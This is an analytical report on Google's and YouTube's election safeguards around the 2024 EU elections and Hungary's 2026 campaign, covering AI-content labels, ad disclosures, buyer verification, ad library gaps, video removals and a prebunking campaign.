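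It checked the labels on videos about two of the hoaxes. In one, Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, had supposedly attacked the former Spanish prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero in the European Parliament. Of 51 videos about this, 25 had the label. In the other, António Costa, the president of the European Council, had supposedly "crushed" Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. Only three of the nine videos still online had the label.

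In February 2025, Maldita.es identified 16 channels that spread a similar story about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the Spanish politician Teresa Ribera. A month later, 12 of the 16 were still available, including channels that had not labelled their videos. The March study gives no figure for labelling in this group, and it doesn't establish whether YouTube or the owners closed the other four channels.

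Maldita.es treats the missing labels as a failure by YouTube, but YouTube's rule covers realistic content, and a synthetic narrator reading over stock photos doesn't necessarily imitate a real person or event. The thumbnails are a better reason for a label because they depict meetings that never took place. The evidence about the voices is also limited. A speech technology specialist judged a sample of them to be synthetic, but Maldita.es acknowledges that no method is infallible.

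Still, creators and YouTube treated near-identical videos differently, which is hard to defend under any reading of the rule. The labels also did little about the main problem. A viewer who saw "altered or synthetic content" on the Meloni video would learn that someone had used software to make it, but not that the confrontation was invented. The sample is small and concerns Spanish politics in 2025, so it can't show how often videos were labelled during the European campaign.

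### Disclosures in election ads

Google's disclosure rule for election ads took effect in mid-November 2023, about four months before YouTube's label. It requires verified election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events". The notice must be clear and placed where people are likely to see it. The rule covers images, video and audio but not text, so it doesn't require campaigns to disclose AI-written slogans.

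Advertisers do not have to disclose edits that do not affect an ad's claims, such as cropping, colour correction or removing red eyes. Background edits are also exempt unless they create a realistic depiction of an actual event. These exemptions are sensible, since a notice on every retouched portrait would soon become meaningless, but they leave advertisers to judge first whether an edit matters. According to Isakowitz, Google then checks compliance using automated classifiers and human reviewers.

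Google's election annex describes the rule but gives no figures for it, such as the number of ads that carried the disclosure or the number Google rejected for lacking one. Google's account establishes only that the rule was in force well before the vote. A low number of disclosures would have been ambiguous anyway, because it could mean that few campaigns used synthetic content or that few admitted it.

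The disclosure rule also covers only verified election advertisers, who have already identified themselves to Google. Someone who avoids verification to run a political ad is unlikely to disclose that the ad is a deepfake. Google's general ban on deceptive manipulated media still applies to that advertiser, but Google has to find the ad itself.

### How common was synthetic political content?

Google concluded in its annex that harmful altered or synthetic political content "did not appear to be widespread" on its platforms. It listed the watermark, the labels and the ad disclosures among the measures that had helped to reduce the risk. It did not give a count, define "harmful" or describe how it had looked for such content.

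Independent evidence is also limited. For its study *Artificial Elections*, AI Forensics collected material in May and June 2024 from French parties' websites and social media accounts, including YouTube. It found that Rassemblement National, Reconquête and Les Patriotes had used AI-made images to promote misleading narratives in the campaigns for the European Parliament elections and the French legislative elections that followed. It also found that neither the parties nor the platforms had adequately disclosed the use of AI. In its own report under the Code, AI Forensics does not say how many images it found or how many appeared on YouTube.

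These findings don't contradict Google, because three parties could have used AI images on several platforms while such content remained uncommon on Google's services, and Google may not have considered the images harmful. The findings do show that established parties used AI images without disclosing them, which is a different problem from the anonymous deepfakes that most warnings before the vote focused on. Parties' own accounts are easy to find and monitor, so these images should have been among the easiest to label.

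From late 2023 into 2024, Google faced a targeted campaign of scam ads that used the likenesses of public figures, often as deepfakes. It set up a dedicated team, trained its automated systems to recognise the ads and changed its rules in March 2024 so that it could suspend the advertisers' accounts more quickly. The ads were meant to take people's money, not to influence their votes, so Google's statement about political content does not cover them. But deepfakes of well-known people still got into Google's ad system in large enough numbers to need a special response.

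Google may well be right that harmful political deepfakes were rare on its platforms, but its finding partly reflects what it could detect. SynthID could identify only the output of Google's own tools, and YouTube's label and the ad disclosure depended largely on people declaring AI-made content. The annex gives no evidence that these measures caused the low numbers, and campaigns may have had little use for deepfakes in 2024.

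## Election ads, misleading videos and prebunking

Google's other safeguards applied to misleading messages whether or not they were made with AI. Google restricted who could buy election ads, YouTube removed videos that broke its rules, and a prebunking campaign tried to prepare viewers for the misleading messages that still reached them.

### How Google controlled election ads

The ad rules were among the oldest measures in the February post. Google introduced buyer verification, the "paid for by" notice and a public ad library for the previous European elections, according to *EU Political Advertising Transparency Report 2019* (Junius, 2019). In 2024 the rules covered "EU election ads", which feature a party, officeholder or candidate at EU or national level, or certain referendums.

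An organisation that wanted to run such an ad had to pass two checks, each of which could take five days. In the first, it gave Google its registration number and proof of its address, and attested that it was based in the EU and that its representative was an EU citizen. In the second, it proved its identity, partly with the representative's government photo ID. Google was supposed to reject its election ads until it had passed both checks.

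Once Google had verified the buyer, it generated the "paid for by" notice automatically for most formats. On Search, the notice appeared in the ad itself, but YouTube viewers had to open "About This Ad" through an icon or a menu to see it. In its February post, Google had promised an "in-ad disclosure that clearly shows who paid", which fits the Search notice but overstates how visible the notice was on YouTube.

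Each ad also went into the library, usually within minutes of first running. Anyone could look up the buyer, the dates, the amount spent, roughly how often the ad had appeared, and the age, gender and location it was aimed at. Buyers could target ads only by those three traits and by context, such as the topic of a web page or video. A party could aim ads at women in Lyon or at videos about farming, but it could not use browsing history to reach people who seemed worried about immigration.

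In the first half of 2024, Google labelled 55,577 election ads from verified buyers in the EU, who spent €13.9 million. It rejected 331,813 ads because the buyer was unverified, about six for every one it labelled. In France, it labelled 160 and rejected 71,648.

These rejections show that Google enforced the rule on a large scale, but they weren't all attempts to deceive voters. Some may have been ads from parties that hadn't finished their paperwork, or business ads that the filter wrongly classified as election ads. The total doesn't measure how many election ads the filter missed.

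### Testing the filter with false ads

In May 2024, the campaign group Global Witness submitted 16 false election ads aimed at Ireland to YouTube, X and TikTok, and withdrew them before they could run. YouTube rejected 14, X rejected all 16 and suspended the account, and TikTok approved all 16, according to Global Witness' *Ireland* (2024). Some ads claimed that polling stations had closed because of disease or that people could vote by text message, and others incited violence against immigrant voters. TikTok blamed one moderator, who had approved the ads after its automated system flagged them.

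YouTube did well, but 16 ads are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely. A filter that catches between about 60% and 98% of such ads could plausibly produce this result. A rejection also doesn't prove that Google recognised the false claim, since Google may block an election ad simply because the buyer is unverified.

Global Witness paid TikTok £10 to run a separate political ad that contained no disinformation, and the ad appeared 12,000 times, according to eNCA's *TikTok fails 'disinformation test' before EU vote, study shows*.

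YouTube's results elsewhere were uneven. Global Witness' *TikTok and YouTube pass new test* (2024) reports that YouTube stopped all the false ads in a later British test but approved all those submitted before India's 2024 election. In 2022 it had approved every ad in a Brazilian test while blocking similar ads in the United States. Irish voters evidently had better protection than Indian or Brazilian voters, which suggests that YouTube's failures were due more to where Google put its effort than to the limits of its systems.

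### Who was behind the von der Leyen ads?

Verification established who had bought an ad, but the buyer was not always the one behind it. In late May, Politico reported that ads promoting Ursula von der Leyen, who was seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, named neither her campaign nor her European People's Party (EPP) as the buyer. The library instead listed MCC AdQuality, a Paris consultancy that had spent €69,300 on 17 ads since mid-March. People had seen the ads tens of millions of times on Search and YouTube, according to Rustavi 2's version of the article, *Ursula von der Leyen failed to disclose she was behind a Google* (2024).

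The EPP's secretary-general confirmed that the consultancy had bought the ads for the party. After Politico's report, the EPP had them listed under its own name. Google said it was investigating but declined to say whether the ads had broken its disclosure rules.

The listing was not illegal at the time. A new EU regulation on political advertising would require such ads to identify their sponsors, but its main rules did not yet apply. However, as heise online's *Transparency* points out, the EPP had signed a voluntary code in which parties promised not to run political ads through intermediaries without correct attribution.

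The ads showed von der Leyen and invited people to follow her campaign, so few viewers would have been misled about whom they supported. The listing did more harm to the library, because anyone using it to add up the EPP's spending would have missed some of the most expensive political ads on Google that spring.

### Gaps in the ad library

Meyer (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of Electoral Advertising on Meta and Google*, examined the two companies' ad libraries for EDMO. Researchers in 15 countries looked up ads run from 1 April to 5 June 2024 by parties that had won seats in the European Parliament. They then checked a selection against 19 transparency requirements in the new regulation.

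Google's library met seven of the requirements, partly met five and failed four. The researchers could not assess the other three because the library does not link to the ads as they originally appeared. Meta's library met nine of the requirements. The results show how far Google's library was from a standard the EU had already adopted, but the regulation did not fully apply until 10 October 2025, so they don't mean that Google broke the law in 2024.

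One of the four failures was that the library did not identify who paid for an ad when the payer was not the sponsor, a gap closely related to the problem with von der Leyen's ads. The library also did not give a method for calculating spending, show whether Google had suspended an earlier version of an ad, or explain how AI helped to target or deliver the ad.

The lack of a keyword search was probably a greater obstacle for journalists and researchers. They could search the library by advertiser or date, but not for ads that mentioned, say, migration or postal voting. To find a misleading ad, they had to know who might have placed it or download the data in bulk and sort through it. Meyer's team had to pick out relevant Google ads by hand, and the team's spending totals include national and local election ads because it could not filter them out.

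Some political ads never entered the library. On 27 May 2024, civil society groups objected in the Civil Liberties Union for Europe's open letter, *Weaknesses in Google's Ad Library Threaten European Election Integrity*, that Google's definition of political advertising was narrower than the usual meaning. If a pressure group bought an ad against immigration that featured no party or politician, the election ad rules would not apply, so the buyer would not need election verification and the ad would not appear in the political library.

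The targeting limits seem to have caused less trouble. Of the 114 parties in Meyer's study, 91 ran ads aimed at all adult ages and 82 ran ads aimed at all genders. Sixty-six parties targeted ads by region, city or postcode, the only narrower method in regular use. These figures combine ads on Google and Meta and are based on a handful of ads per party.

### The end of political ads in the EU

On 14 November 2024, Google announced that it would stop serving political ads in the EU before the regulation took effect, instead of bringing its library up to the new standard (Kroeber-Riel, 2024, *An update on political advertising in the European Union*). Google argued that the law defined political advertising so broadly that it could cover ads on a very wide range of issues, which would be hard to identify reliably at scale.

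Google still faced that difficulty after banning the ads, because it had to recognise them in order to block them. Its *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* uses the regulation's definition for the ban. Google asked advertisers to declare whether they planned to run political ads, and a "yes" automatically triggered the restrictions. This works well when advertisers answer honestly. Civil society groups also warned, in Liberties' *Joint Civil Society Statement* (2024), that the ban would restrict people's access to political debate.

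The ban took effect on 22 September 2025. Its first major test was Hungary, which was due to vote in April 2026. Fidesz, then the governing party, and its allies had a lot to lose from an effective ban. According to EDMO's *The Houdini Ads*, they had paid for 87% of the roughly €10.6 million that political advertisers spent on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025.

Some Fidesz-linked ads kept running in the first days of the ban because Google had classed them as "Arts & Entertainment" or "Education". Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2025) collects these early findings from Hungarian journalists and the research institute Political Capital. Telex's *Google didn't anticipate Fidesz not declaring their ads as political* (2025) found other ads under "telecommunication" and "corporate", with a Polish company listed as a funder.

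Google's records of older ads also changed. Political Capital found that 60–70% of the past year's ads from major Hungarian parties had moved into non-political categories, including "Home & Garden". The library later listed 22 September as the end date for ads that journalists had seen running after that day.

An expert consulted by Telex could only speculate about the backdating. The new categories affected opposition parties as well as Fidesz, so they may have been a clumsy side effect of deleting the political category. But they made the ban look more effective in the public record than it had been. Google also closed its separate library of EU political ads. The old ads remained in its general library, subject to its retention rules, but that library is harder to search.

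There is less evidence from later in the campaign. In April 2026, Liberties reported finding no detailed public evidence of advertisers evading the ban on YouTube on the scale seen on Meta's platforms. It cautioned that this didn't rule out evasion, because Google's withdrawal had left outsiders with little to examine. *The Enforcement Gap Hungary 2026* (Krekó, Tilistyák and Nazari, 2026) was more critical, finding "significant and recurring gaps" in how large platforms handled political ads and coordinated fake activity. The report covers ad campaigns on Google, but its most detailed case is an influence operation on Facebook.

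The ban replaced an incomplete record of political ads with almost no record. In 2024, a journalist could discover within weeks that a consultancy had bought von der Leyen's ads. A Hungarian journalist in 2026 could have found a disguised ad only by chance or by already suspecting who was running it.

### Misleading videos on YouTube

Most political videos on YouTube are not ads, so these checks did not apply to them. By 9 June 2024, YouTube had closed more than 1,000 channels and removed more than 140 videos about the EU elections for breaking its rules. Over 60% of those videos had fewer than 100 views when YouTube removed them. Google separately reports that YouTube closed 240 channels after investigating coordinated influence operations in the EU, but does not make clear whether the total of more than 1,000 includes them.

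The early removals are encouraging, since a video with fewer than 100 views has done little damage. But up to 40% of the removed videos had reached at least 100 views, and Google does not say how widely those videos were seen. It also does not estimate how many rule-breaking videos stayed up.

Google also took part in a rapid response system that let fact-checkers and civil society groups alert platforms to urgent threats. YouTube received six alerts, while Search and Google's ad business received none. Google concluded that its ordinary reporting channels were working, though it is also possible that the groups found little to report or doubted that reporting would help.

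For an outside view, Maldita.es' *Platform Response to Disinformation during the EU Election 2024* looked at 1,321 posts on five platforms that fact-checkers had found to be false, partly false or AI-generated between 1 February and 6 June. Researchers opened each post to see whether the platform had taken any visible action, such as removing it or adding a label. The study gives percentages for each platform, and the counts below follow from them:

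| Platform | Posts | No visible action |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 573 | 64 (11%) |
| Instagram | 41 | 12 (29%) |
| TikTok | 75 | 45 (60%) |
| X | 583 | 412 (71%) |
| YouTube | 49 | 37 (76%) |
| Total | 1,321 | 570 (43%) |

The study's summary gives the overall share without visible action as 45%, but its detailed results give 43%. The platform figures support 43%.

YouTube had the worst record of the five platforms, though its sample was only 49 videos. Two had disappeared, five carried a United Nations information panel about climate change, and five had a label identifying the source as state or public media. None of these responses identified a false claim or explained why it was false. Facebook, by contrast, had labeled 77% of the posts in its sample with a link to a fact-check.

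The most-watched of the 37 untouched videos had more than half a million views. In it, a German YouTuber claimed that von der Leyen had lifted the EU's planned 2035 ban on new combustion-engine cars. YouTube was showing ads alongside the video.

YouTube's bans on election falsehoods and harmful manipulated media don't cover every false statement about cars or vaccines, so many of the 37 videos were probably within its rules. The study therefore doesn't show that YouTube failed to enforce those rules in three-quarters of cases. However, YouTube took no visible action on any video in the study's "election integrity" category, where its rules should matter most.

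The researchers would also have recorded no action if YouTube had recommended a video less often, because outsiders can't see such changes. The sample probably also makes YouTube look worse, because fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are already spreading and would rarely have picked up a video that YouTube removed before its hundredth view. But the study may overstate YouTube's role in the disappearance of the two missing videos, since it counts a video as removed even if the uploader deleted it.

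The 1,321 posts used as evidence against Google came from Elections24Check, the fact-checkers' database that Google had pledged in March to fund, and did fund. Google's funding doesn't seem to have softened the fact-checkers' conclusions, but people watching the false videos on YouTube mostly never saw the fact-checks it paid for.

EU officials had wanted Google to add fact-checks to search results and YouTube videos and to use them in ranking. In January 2025, Axios reported that the company had told the European Commission it would do neither. Google also said it would withdraw from the Code's fact-checking commitments before the Code became part of the DSA framework.

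### The prebunking campaign

Prebunking avoids having to catch each false video. Google ran its prebunking campaign with Jigsaw, its unit for research on online threats. Short video ads on social media explained three techniques: decontextualisation, or presenting real material in a false setting; scapegoating, or blaming a group for a complex problem; and discrediting, or attacking a person's reputation to avoid their argument. Google made the videos available in all EU languages, as promised, and added Arabic, Russian and Turkish.

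The ads ran for five weeks from 15 May in the five countries named in the February post. Voting in all five ended on 9 June, so more than a week of the campaign came too late for the European elections. Those last days may still have been useful in France, where President Macron had called a snap parliamentary election for 30 June.

Google reports that the campaign reached more than 120 million unique viewers, equivalent to nearly half of the five countries' roughly 260 million inhabitants, and calls it the largest prebunking initiative ever run on social media. But Google doesn't explain how long someone had to watch to count as a viewer, and many people skip ads as soon as they can. About 1.14 million people viewed media literacy resources from the partners featured on the campaign's websites, equivalent to about 1% of the video audience.

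The election annex contains no test of what those viewers learned. The closest evidence is an earlier YouTube experiment that also involved Jigsaw. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes showing prebunking ads to about 5.4 million Americans, almost a million of whom watched for at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, YouTube asked some viewers, and a control group that had not seen the ads, to identify the manipulation technique in a sample post.

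The viewers did about 5% better on average than the control group. The effect is small, but the ads were cheap, and because they competed with everything else on YouTube, the result is more realistic than one from a laboratory. Fewer than one in five people shown the ads watched for half a minute. At the same rate, a little over 20 million of the European campaign's audience of 120 million would have watched that long.

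The benefits may also fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants, which found that the effects of prebunking texts and videos could last for a month and that reminders slowed the decline. A voter who saw one of Google's ads in mid-May could therefore still have benefited on 9 June if they had paid as much attention as the study participants did.

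Both studies tested skills such as recognising manipulation and did not measure how people vote. Prebunking is also better suited to some falsehoods than others. A lesson on decontextualisation could help someone question an old photograph that a party presents as new, but it would be little use against a simple false claim that the polls close at six.
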